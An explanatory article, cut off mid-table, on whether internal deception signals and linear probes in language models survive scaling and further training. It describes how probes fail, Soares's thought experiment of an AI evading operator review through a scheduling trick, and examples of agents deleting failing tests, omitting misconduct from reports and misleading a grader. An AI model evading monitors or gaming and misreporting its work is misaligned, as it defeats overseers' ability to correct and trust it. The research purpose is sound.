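# Whether internal signals of misbehavior in weak AI models persist in stronger or further-trained models

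## What it would mean for a misbehavior signal to persist

A misbehavior signal is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that is correlated with lying, cheating or other conduct its developers did not want. Researchers can read these patterns with fairly simple tools, which in many experiments separate a model's lies from its honest answers without looking at the text. Most of these experiments use models that are small by the standards of 2026, and misbehavior that the experimenters asked for. The question is whether the signals persist when a model is made larger, trained further, or trained against the tools that detect them, or when it deceives without being asked to.

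Whether these signals persist determines how much researchers can learn about dangerous models from harmless ones. Safety researchers' worst case is scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers so it can pursue them later. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples it could confidently label as strategic deception of this kind. So researchers study weaker models and cruder lies. If the signals persist, a detector's success on a model too weak to do much harm is evidence that it will work on a more dangerous one. If they don't, the detector may be worse than useless, because a broken detector raises no alarm, just as a working one would raise none on an honest model.

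### Activations, directions and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds a list of numbers for it, called its activations. In a large model, each list has several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants, each layer computes an update and adds it to the list from the layer below, so information added in early layers can survive into later ones. The updates come from attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each token.

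A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, with one dimension per number. Much of the work on model internals assumes that a concept such as "this statement is false" corresponds to a direction in that space. On this assumption, the concept is more strongly present the farther an activation extends along the direction, and adding the direction to the activations pushes the model's behavior toward the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. It also warns against assuming that a concept has only one direction. For instance, a model may encode refusal in several layers and components, so a direction that steers refusal may capture only part of how the model encodes it.

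A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behavior. It describes how a model gets from input to output, whereas a direction describes what the model represents. In a well-studied example, two attention heads together continue repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, they find the earlier A B and predict that C comes next.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. A linear probe turns an activation h into a single score:

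w·h + b

Here w is a list of numbers the same length as h. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which measures how far h extends along the direction w. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount. Researchers collect activations from labeled cases, such as honest and deceptive replies, and fit w and b so that the deceptive cases score high. A simpler method sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. Either way, researchers must choose a threshold, and the probe flags any case that scores above it.

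Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model holds and at which layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes how researchers have since turned them into safety monitors. Probes are appealing partly because they reuse numbers the model has already computed, so they need little extra computation. The alternative is often a second language model that reads every reply.

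Researchers score probes in several ways, and the scores can disagree badly. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is calculated without choosing a threshold for raising an alarm. Balanced accuracy, which depends on a threshold, averages the share of bad cases the probe flags and the share of good cases it lets pass. A probe that never flags anything therefore gets 0.5, however rare the bad cases are. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closest to what a monitor has to do. The researcher sets the threshold so that the probe flags a chosen share of good cases, often 1%, and then measures the share of bad cases it catches. Even at 1%, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. If a monitor read a million replies and 100 were deceptive, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and at most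 100 true ones.

A probe can have a high AUROC but poor recall at a low false-positive rate. Suppose 2% of the good cases score above every bad case, and the other 98% score below every bad case. The AUROC is then 0.98, but at a 1% false-positive rate the probe catches no bad cases, because the threshold must be above all their scores. The AUROC can also stay stable when a fixed threshold no longer works. If an update to the model raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but more harmless prompts can score above the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while they swapped in updated versions of public models. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

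### The Apollo probe

For example, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The researchers worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and tried two kinds of training data. One used contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other used responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

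In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuild the probe trained on contrasting instructions. The training text consists of factual statements from an existing dataset, placed after an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. The researchers cut off the last five words of each statement, record the activations at the last five remaining tokens, and fit a classifier at a single layer to tell the two instructions apart. The finished probe scores every token of a new reply and averages the scores. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe should flag 1% of replies in ordinary chat.

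The probe learns from half-finished sentences about trivial subjects, which the model did not write. The tests were much closer to real misconduct. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception. They called such probes promising for future monitoring but not yet a robust defense.

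The recall figure has not held up well. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method as described gives each reply one averaged score and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the replies and took the 99th percentile. Token scores and reply averages are distributed differently, so this threshold need not be the one that 1% of harmless replies exceed. Setting the threshold from reply averages lowered recall on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

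That correction affects only one test set, and it doesn't change the AUROCs, which use no threshold. The probe still ranks deceptive replies well above honest ones. But the way a percentile was computed changed whether the probe caught a quarter of the deceptive replies, even though the model itself had not changed. Researchers have to rule out errors like this before claiming that a signal has faded or survived.

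### Four questions in one

Suppose a probe works on a model today, and then the model changes. Asking whether the signal persists can mean any of the following:

1. Can a newly trained probe still read the property?
2. Does the old probe still work?
3. Do the same components still cause the behavior?
4. Does the serious form of the behavior involve the old representation at all?

People often confuse these questions, but a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The difference between the old probe and a new one is the easiest to see because it can be drawn in two dimensions.

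Suppose a model's activations have two numbers instead of thousands, with honest replies at (0, 0) and bad ones at (2, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −1 subtracts 1 from the first coordinate and flags any score above zero, so honest replies score −1 and bad ones score +1. The developers then update the model, and bad replies move to (0.5, 2) while honest ones stay at (0, 0). A frozen probe, one left unchanged after the update, gives the bad replies a score of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and misses all of them.

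But the bad replies are no harder to tell from the honest ones than before. The distance between the two points has grown slightly, from 2 to about 2.06. A probe refit on the updated model's activations can use the direction (0.5, 2) with b at −2.125. It then scores honest replies at −2.125 and bad ones at +2.125.

Real activations vary, so suppose each kind of reply is spread around its point in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The frozen probe's recall then drops from about 98% to 16%, and its balanced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.57. Its AUROC drops only from 0.998 to 0.76, because the bad replies average 0.5 and the others average 0, so the bad replies still tend to rank higher. The refit probe's AUROC is back at 0.998.

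Something similar happens in real models. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), harmful completions moved across a fixed probe's boundary during training until the probe flagged none of them, although they remained separable from the benign ones. Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) formally tests for persistence by training a probe on one model's activations, updating the model, and measuring how the unchanged probe performs on the updated model's activations.

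Other cases are less clear-cut than the drawing. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of probes refit during training fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss may mean that the model no longer holds some of the information, or that it holds it in a form this kind of probe can't read. The comparison alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

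*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives an example of each kind of failure. Under one training objective, even freshly trained probes lost accuracy, which the paper interprets as a loss of the information itself. Under ordinary continued training, the information had only moved. A map from new activations back to old ones, fitted without labels, restored the old probes in all nine cases. Rotating the space corrected only about half of the drift, so training does more than turn the direction.

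Refitting can also mislead, because the new probe may have learned something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares truth probes across different sets of instructions to a model. The probes were fitted on the model's dealings with an ally and tested on its dealings with a rival, whom it often deceived. Under one set of instructions, a refit probe and a frozen one both classified the held-out ally cases perfectly. On the rival cases, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refit probe 0.080, which means the refit probe's ranking was almost completely reversed. Both were tested on the same model and the same cases, so the difference came entirely from the probes. According to the paper, a frozen probe is not automatically the better measurement either.

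### What a readable signal leaves open

Neither kind of probe shows what causes the behavior. Barez and colleagues stress that activations can contain leftover information that no later layer uses, and a probe will detect it just as well. Finding causes requires an intervention, such as erasing the probe's direction from the activations, running the rest of the model and checking whether the behavior changes. In the two-dimensional example, erasing the second coordinate would put the bad replies at (0.5, 0), near the honest ones, but only running the rest of the model can show whether the replies become honest. If the behavior doesn't change, the result is also hard to interpret, because a second copy of the information may be sustaining the behavior.

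The components that produce a lie and the direction a probe reads can therefore change independently. The same attention heads might go on producing the lie but write their output along a new direction, in which case the frozen probe would fail. Or, after training, other components might produce the lie with output that happens to fall along the old direction. The probe would then still work, but removing the original components would no longer disable the lie.

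The hardest question to test is whether serious deception uses the old representation at all. Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned from strategic deception. A model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may be responding by reflex, whereas a poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. The two may have little in common internally, and they expect simpler forms of deception to use their own mechanisms rather than a shared "deception" feature. Strategic deception might not have a dedicated feature either. Smith and colleagues compare it to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to unmask another's attack, but finds each one through search without representing the tactic internally.

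In the example, a scheming model's activations might sit at (0, 0) like the honest ones and differ only along a third, unlabeled axis. Researchers could refit a probe to find that axis, but they would need confirmed cases of scheming to train it on, and the field lacks these. For scheming, the case that matters most, they therefore have to rely on probes trained on something milder. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently have no way to show that such a probe works on a scheming model, even if it does. They don't claim that these probes will fail.

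## The argument that serious scheming would run on new circuitry

Smith and colleagues leave open whether a probe trained on mild lies would work on a scheming model. One argument gives a reason to expect that it wouldn't:

1. The lies in most experiments are local acts. Something in the prompt cues the lie, and nothing has to continue after the reply ends.
2. Serious scheming also needs a lasting goal, awareness of oversight, and planning over many steps.
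3. The computation behind scheming is therefore at least partly new.
4. A probe trained without examples of that computation need not respond to it.

The first premise fits the training data better than the tests. The Apollo probe was trained on statements about trivial subjects that followed an instruction to deceive, but in the insider-trading test nobody told the model to lie. Even there, the scenario in the prompt supplied both the motive and the opportunity, so the model did not need a goal of its own.

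The third premise requires only some of a scheming model's computation to be new. The model would still use its ordinary knowledge of language, people and computers. Whether a probe still works depends on whether the new computation feeds into the part of the model that the probe reads or bypasses it.

The fourth premise follows from how researchers fit probes. In the simple method that subtracts one average from another, w is a weighted sum of the training activations. The same is true of a classifier fitted with the usual penalty on large weights:

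w = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Suppose scheming adds a pattern u to the model's activations, at right angles to every activation hᵢ in the training set. Each product hᵢ·u is then zero, so the product w·u with the probe's weights is zero too, and the probe's score stays the same however strong the pattern becomes. A real pattern would probably overlap with directions that did vary in the training data, perhaps for an irrelevant reason such as the tone of a reply. The probe may have learned positive or negative weights along those directions, so scheming could raise its score or lower it, and a lower score would make the scheming model look more honest than an honest one.

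### Deception without a deception mechanism

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, made a more radical version of the argument in his 2023 essay *Deep Deceptiveness*. In his version, deception comes from general reasoning, and the model may have no part dedicated to it, new or old.

Soares imagines an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and an internal mechanism now shuts down any line of thought that resembles deceiving them. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The operators are stopping to review them, but the AI can't pursue that thought because its training suppressed thinking about how to avoid review. It can still treat the delays like any other obstacle, so it restates the problem in an abstract form that has worked for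 strategy games and network routing. The operators become nodes in a graph, with weights for how carefully each one checks. A search of the graph then produces a schedule in which the AI waits for a particular weekday and sends the long request after a dozen or so much smaller ones. This gets the AI around its overseers without any single step that looked like deception.

On Soares's account, this happens because deceiving the operators really would serve the AI's goals. That is a fact about the world, and a good general problem-solver tends to find such facts. Developers can train an AI to avoid the obvious routes to this fact, but training it to stop restating hard problems would cripple it. Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific, and he doesn't think the problem is impossible to solve. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception would not serve, or one that never works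 out that deception would serve its goals, though he expects the second to take far more understanding of the AI's thinking than optimists assume.

The essay is a thought experiment about training against deception, so it can't show that probes will fail, but it describes a way they could. There is no reason to expect a probe trained on prompted lies to respond to a scheduling problem on a graph. The AI in the story still represents information about oversight, since the graph includes how carefully each operator checks. But the AI uses the same kind of graph for harmless problems, so detecting the graph would not be enough to identify deception.

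### What a schemer still has to keep track of

The best reply starts from what successful lying requires. Suppose an agent has sabotaged a file, and an auditor asks whether anyone has changed it. To lie reliably, the agent needs some record of what it did and has to give an answer that contradicts it. It also has to keep track of what it has told the auditor, or its next answer may contradict the last one. Even if the plan behind the lie is new, the lie itself conflicts with information the model holds, just as a prompted lie does.

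This could easily happen in a transformer, where each layer adds to what earlier layers computed. New planning circuitry might add something equivalent to "deny it" to the activations, and older circuitry in later layers might turn that into a false sentence. A probe that reads those later layers would then respond to the lie whatever the motive. The Apollo results fit this account, because a probe trained on trivial statements ranked concealed insider trading correctly.

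The reply is much weaker for an agent that never states a falsehood. Suppose a coding agent deletes three tests that its program fails, runs the rest, and truthfully reports that all 212 tests pass. Or suppose it accurately summarizes a day's work but leaves out the ten minutes it spent copying passwords. Neither report contains a statement that conflicts with what the model represents as true, so a probe for knowing falsehood has nothing to detect. The reports are deceptive because the reader will conclude something different from what the agent has recorded.

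Researchers who build lie detectors recognize this gap. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines lying as intentionally stating something incorrect, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, meant to mislead for advantage, so changing the subject to something true can be deception without lying. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. After competing in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, expect deception in long tasks to take the form of omission or distorted reporting, which is harder to label and detect.

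A direct question can narrow the gap if somebody thinks of it, because an agent asked whether it deleted any tests must admit it, lie or evade.

A broader form of the reply would cover omissions. Perhaps models represent an intention to mislead, whether they carry it out with a false statement or a true one. The Apollo training method was aimed at something like this, since the cut-off statements leave the probe little to learn from except the instruction to deceive. The broader reply works only if models represent that intention in much the same way across different kinds of deception.

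### Whether deception is one thing inside a model

Some of the best evidence for a general representation comes from the game Among Us, in which two impostors hide among five crewmates, kill them off, and try to talk their way out of suspicion. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had language models play it, giving them the rules but no examples of deceptive play. They tested probes on Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft. The probes were trained on data unrelated to the game, such as the model's answers to factual questions after it was told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The probes consistently reached AUROCs above 0.95, even when applied only to the deceptive statement and not to the reasoning before it.

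One probe scored 0.94 on lying and 0.99 on deception in the broader sense. The higher score may not show that the probe can detect misleading truths, because in this game the deception label nearly coincides with being an impostor. Impostors have a different role and different available actions from the start, so a probe could score very well by detecting the role without responding to anything in the statement itself.

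The same study gives a reason to doubt that the signals it found drive the behavior. The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.3-70B to break its activations down into many separate features without using labels. Two of these features detected deception well. But steering the model with such features didn't make the impostors lie less at any setting. Weak steering left their play unchanged, and stronger steering made them hallucinate.

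Results are much less uniform across different kinds of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, tested the Apollo method on a smaller model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, with ten deception datasets. With the standard instructions, to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, the probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset where the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, but only 0.374 on one where the model contradicts facts it knows because it is under pressure. On that second dataset, the probe tended to rank the lies as more honest than the truthful answers.

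Natarajan and colleagues then trained probes on instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the earlier score of 0.374 to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. The researchers conclude that developers should build probes for the specific threats they face. The reported gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran all the specialized probes on each dataset and kept the best score, whereas someone monitoring a possible schemer wouldn't know which probe to choose.

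Still, the 16 kinds of deception did not need 16 separate signals. When the researchers compared the scores from different probes, six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another. The rest fell into a few more clusters, which suggests a handful of directions rather than a single one. Concealment and partial truth were in the same cluster as overt lies, which mildly supports the broader reply. The support is limited because correlations in that cluster went as low as 0.52, and because the researchers trained every probe on the same plain factual statements with different instructions in front, never on a real omission.

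EleutherAI's contest results are worse for a general deception probe. The models had between 27 and 120 billion parameters, so small size doesn't obviously explain the results. The team trained more than ten variants of linear probe, and results that looked promising on the development data often fell to chance or below on new data. After the contest, the team ran five fixed probes across a large collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but was significantly inverted on at least one, giving deceptive replies lower scores than honest ones. EleutherAI's final entry used a single probe, and only when the conversation involved tools and a second model had found no factual claims to check.

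Unlike a blind probe, an inverted probe still separates the two groups, but it scores them in the wrong order. EleutherAI's researchers think the probes pick up real signals whose role changes with context. Reversing the scores would fix the problem on a dataset where the probe is known to be inverted, but detecting the inversion requires labeled examples, and none exist for scheming.

Hopkins and colleagues found the same pattern using fine-tuned models instead of probes. They trained Gemma 3 models to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" about conversations, using lies that open-weight models had told in 12 settings. On the kinds of lie included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On held-out kinds it plateaued at 0.70 to 0.75, and more varied training data did not help. The detectors transferred mostly between lies that were similar on the surface. For example, a detector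 trained on models denying that they could draw pictures from text characters did well on models deliberately playing bad chess, which also involves a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

A fine-tuned detector can use far more of the model than a linear probe can, so its failure is some evidence against an easily accessible, general representation of lying. But the detector also has more ways to learn a shortcut. The labels were also unreliable, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases with the full facts. If some of the "lies" were really confusion or reflexive agreement with the user, a perfect detector of deliberate lying would have scored badly too.

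These failures support the fourth premise of the argument more than the third. The probes missed kinds of deception absent from their training data, and none of that deception required a lasting goal or long-range planning. Different kinds of deception may have little in common inside the model, or they may share a signal that probes miss because their training data contain easier cues.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* supports the second explanation, at least for one small model. When probes on Llama-3.1-8B were restricted to a small subset of the training activations' principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), they transferred to three held-out deception datasets almost as well as probes trained on those datasets. So a shared signal was present, mixed with others that did not transfer. The method can't be used to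 test the new-circuitry argument, though, because every component comes from the training activations, and a direction used only in scheming would not be among them.

Better training data may also help. *SynthDeception* (2026), from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes an earlier project in which the researchers assembled what they call the largest deception dataset yet for training probes. The resulting probes could detect deception and sabotage in simulated tasks better than monitors built from leading AI models, which saw only the agent's actions. This is one of the more encouraging results for the broader reply, because sabotage need not involve a false statement. However, the simulated agents were acting out scenarios that researchers had designed, and Cooney and colleagues found that detectors that work on prompted lies do much worse on models that have acquired something to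 hide through training.

### When a model speaks as someone else

The reply depends on a model keeping track of the truth while it asserts something else. That assumption may fail in role-play, where a model that has stated that the Earth orbits the Sun can assert the opposite while playing Aristotle. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ask whether role-play changes only the model's output or also what it internally represents as true.

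Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, ran a version of this test on Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. The models called 41 to 89% of the false beliefs of 1500 true when asked to answer as a European scholar living then, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also shifted toward "true". Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations, which should have restored most of the modern answers if the persona worked by changing what the model represents along those directions. But the persona's effect shrank by only 0 to 13%. Readings from another probe, at the position of the answer, correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, yet that probe's direction accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect.

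This causes two problems for the reply. First, a probe whose reading moves with the persona would not flag the falsehood as a lie. Second, if the answer mostly doesn't depend on the probe's direction, further training could change one without changing the other. A signal that doesn't cause a behavior can still be a good warning of it, but there is then less reason to expect the signal to last just because the behavior does.

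A scholar from 1500 isn't trying to fool anyone, however, so this case is not very close to scheming. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports similar evidence from different methods: models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and this affects how well probes work. Researchers usually extract the directions for such traits while the model is acting as a standard assistant, and a model pursuing its own aims may not stay close to that role.

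### Reading activations without labels

All of the probes above needed labeled examples of deception. To look for circuitry that nobody has examples of, researchers need a method that describes whatever is in the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed one such method at Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It translates an activation into text and then checks the translation by turning the text back into an activation.

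It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with a slot in it. The researchers put an activation h in the slot, where the numbers for an ordinary word would go, and the verbalizer writes a short description, z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer that h came from, and it produces a new activation, AR(z). The error is the squared distance between the two:

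‖h − AR(z)‖²

If the description left out something important about h, the reconstructor should have trouble recovering it.

Training has two stages. Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first have another model summarize many passages of text. They train the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. The second stage drops the summaries and trains both models to reduce the reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those with a lower error. A penalty for drifting too far from its starting behavior helps keep the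 text readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it recovers every activation perfectly. The first stage reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8. The error measures only reconstruction, so the descriptions could carry information in a hidden code. The researchers checked for this and found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

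### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one case, the researchers rigged a software tool to return 492 for a calculation whose right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer rather than the tool's. Words about deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method that traces which features influence an output supported the first part of that account. A probe that only flagged the reply as deceptive would not have distinguished registering a discrepancy from planning to deceive.

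Another finding concerns awareness of oversight, which scheming requires under the second premise. In a well-known safety test, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

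To find out how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions this way, which they treated as roughly the noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being in a test. Nobody can check the descriptions against what the model represented, but the rates rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened an internal direction for test awareness, and they tended to fall when the test prompts were more realistic. The rates are useful for comparing tests, but they are not the probability that the model suspected a test.

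The researchers could also use a description to change the model's behavior. In one toy setting, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is evidence that the description had captured something the answer depended on, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show.

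In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the method picked up something closer to real deception. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The method's output described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though none of this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

### How far to rely on it

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several nearby tokens. But they could only check claims about the model's input text. It is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's plans, which are the claims that matter for scheming.

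The method can also miss things. When it explains 70% of the variance, the other 30% is lost, and a rare or faint pattern adds so little to the error that training does little to make the verbalizer describe it. The choice of layer also matters. When agents used the method to investigate a model with a hidden motive, it helped them identify the motive without access to the training data, but the output of versions trained at a later layer did not mention the motive.

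Soares's story suggests a further difficulty. If a model evaded its overseers by solving a scheduling problem, a verbalizer's accurate description might mention a graph, some weights and a suitable weekday. A person or another model would still have to recognize the schedule as a way of avoiding review. Even so, the description would be more useful than a low probe score with no explanation.

Other tools that need no deception labels are in development. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens uses one linear map per layer, calculated from how small changes in the activations affect later computation. In their tests, the new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but they present the work as preliminary.

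Anthropic now treats this kind of work as a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that its interpretability team has shifted from trying to describe neural networks completely to safety work that can pay off within about 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes its written reasoning a less dependable guide. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

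## How model size changes what probes can read

A newly trained probe usually works better on a larger model. Wu and Wei (2026) measured this improvement in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* by training probes on 20 open-weight models from five families. The models had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and each probe learned from 32 to one million labeled examples. All 20 were base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants.

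### Six datasets of near-identical pairs

Probes can score well because their tests are easy. On 14 public safety datasets, Wu and Wei tested a classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in each text. Its AUROC was at least 0.70 on every dataset and reached 1.00 on the easiest. A probe tested on such data may be detecting vocabulary, and it may score so high with a few dozen labels that using a larger model cannot improve the result.

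They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the part of the text that decides the label. For example, the truth dataset pairs the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army with the false statement that he served in the United States Marine Corps. The facts cover 37 relations, such as birthplace and political party, and the test uses relations that are not in the training data.

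In the sycophancy dataset, a user makes one of these claims and the assistant agrees in the same words whether the claim is true or false, so the label depends only on whether it is false. The policy dataset shows the same content next to a rule it breaks or a rule it doesn't. The harm dataset pairs a harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as a question about printing twenty-pound notes and one about printing stage money. The remaining two datasets place these requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules, or inside the emails, web pages and tool outputs that an AI agent reads.

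Wu and Wei compared two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is an ordinary linear probe that reads one layer at the last token of the prompt. The all-layer probe, which Anthropic designed for its jailbreak defenses, reads every layer at every token, smooths the token scores and takes the highest.

### Error falls steadily with size

Wu and Wei define a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. They trained the all-layer probe on a million truth labels for each of the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba. The error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. When both size and error are on logarithmic scales, the seven points lie close to a straight line, which means they follow a power law:

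E(N) = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. A is the error at one billion parameters, about 0.15, and α sets how fast the error falls, about 0.22. For models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, this gives:

E(7) = 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) ≈ 0.098

E(70) = 0.15 × 70^(−0.22) ≈ 0.059

Each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14%, so halving the error takes a model roughly 23 times as large. All seven models had errors within 0.012 of the law's prediction, but even a gap that small can matter when a developer has a fixed target. For example, the law predicts an error just under 0.10 for the 7B model, but its measured error never got that low.

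A probe with lower error isn't necessarily a usable monitor. Suppose the probe's scores for true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width. The smallest model's error of 0.18 then corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations between their centers, and the largest model's error of 0.056 to a gap of about 2.2. If the threshold is set so that the probe wrongly flags 1% of true statements, it would catch about 15% of false statements in the smallest model and 47% in the largest.

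The error also fell with size in the other four families. Doubling the model's size cut it by 24% in Qwen3.5, 21% in Google's Gemma 4, 11% in OLMo-3 and 7% in Ministral-3. Wu and Wei found a downward trend in all 30 combinations of task and family, and for both kinds of probe. But some of the slopes are nearly flat. On policy violations in Gemma 4, for example, a doubling reduced the error by less than 3%.

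Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Wu and Wei tested the last-token probe on two such models from families they had already measured. Each behaved like an ordinary model whose size was somewhat below the mixture's total parameter count but much larger than the number of parameters it uses for each token.

### Why a larger model needs fewer labels

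The size law describes the floor that the error approaches when labels are plentiful. A second law describes how the error gets there:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D·√N)

D is the number of labels, and B is a constant shared by every model size in a family, about 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5. With no labels, the final fraction equals 1, so the error is 0.5. As D grows, the fraction shrinks toward zero and the error falls toward its floor. The error is halfway from 0.5 to its floor when D equals B/√N.

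Each label counts for more in a larger model because the formula multiplies the number of labels by the square root of model size in billions of parameters. With 1,000 labels, a probe on a 7B model still has 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 × √7), or about 56%, of the distance to its error floor left to cover, compared with 29% for a probe on a 70B model. The predicted errors are about 0.32 and 0.19, which differ by much more than the two floors do.

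The measurements follow the law only roughly. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the halfway point fell from 8,177 labels at 0.5B to 243 at 72B, whereas the shared constant predicts about 4,900 and 400. Reaching an error of 0.20 took 6,200 labels on the 7B model, twice as many as on the 3B model. Across all 70 measurements on Qwen2.5, the law's predictions were typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115.

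The tasks also vary widely, as these results from Wu and Wei for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 show:

| Task | Cut in error per doubling of size | Labels to reach an error of 0.10 at 7B | The same at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 25% | 920 | 120 |
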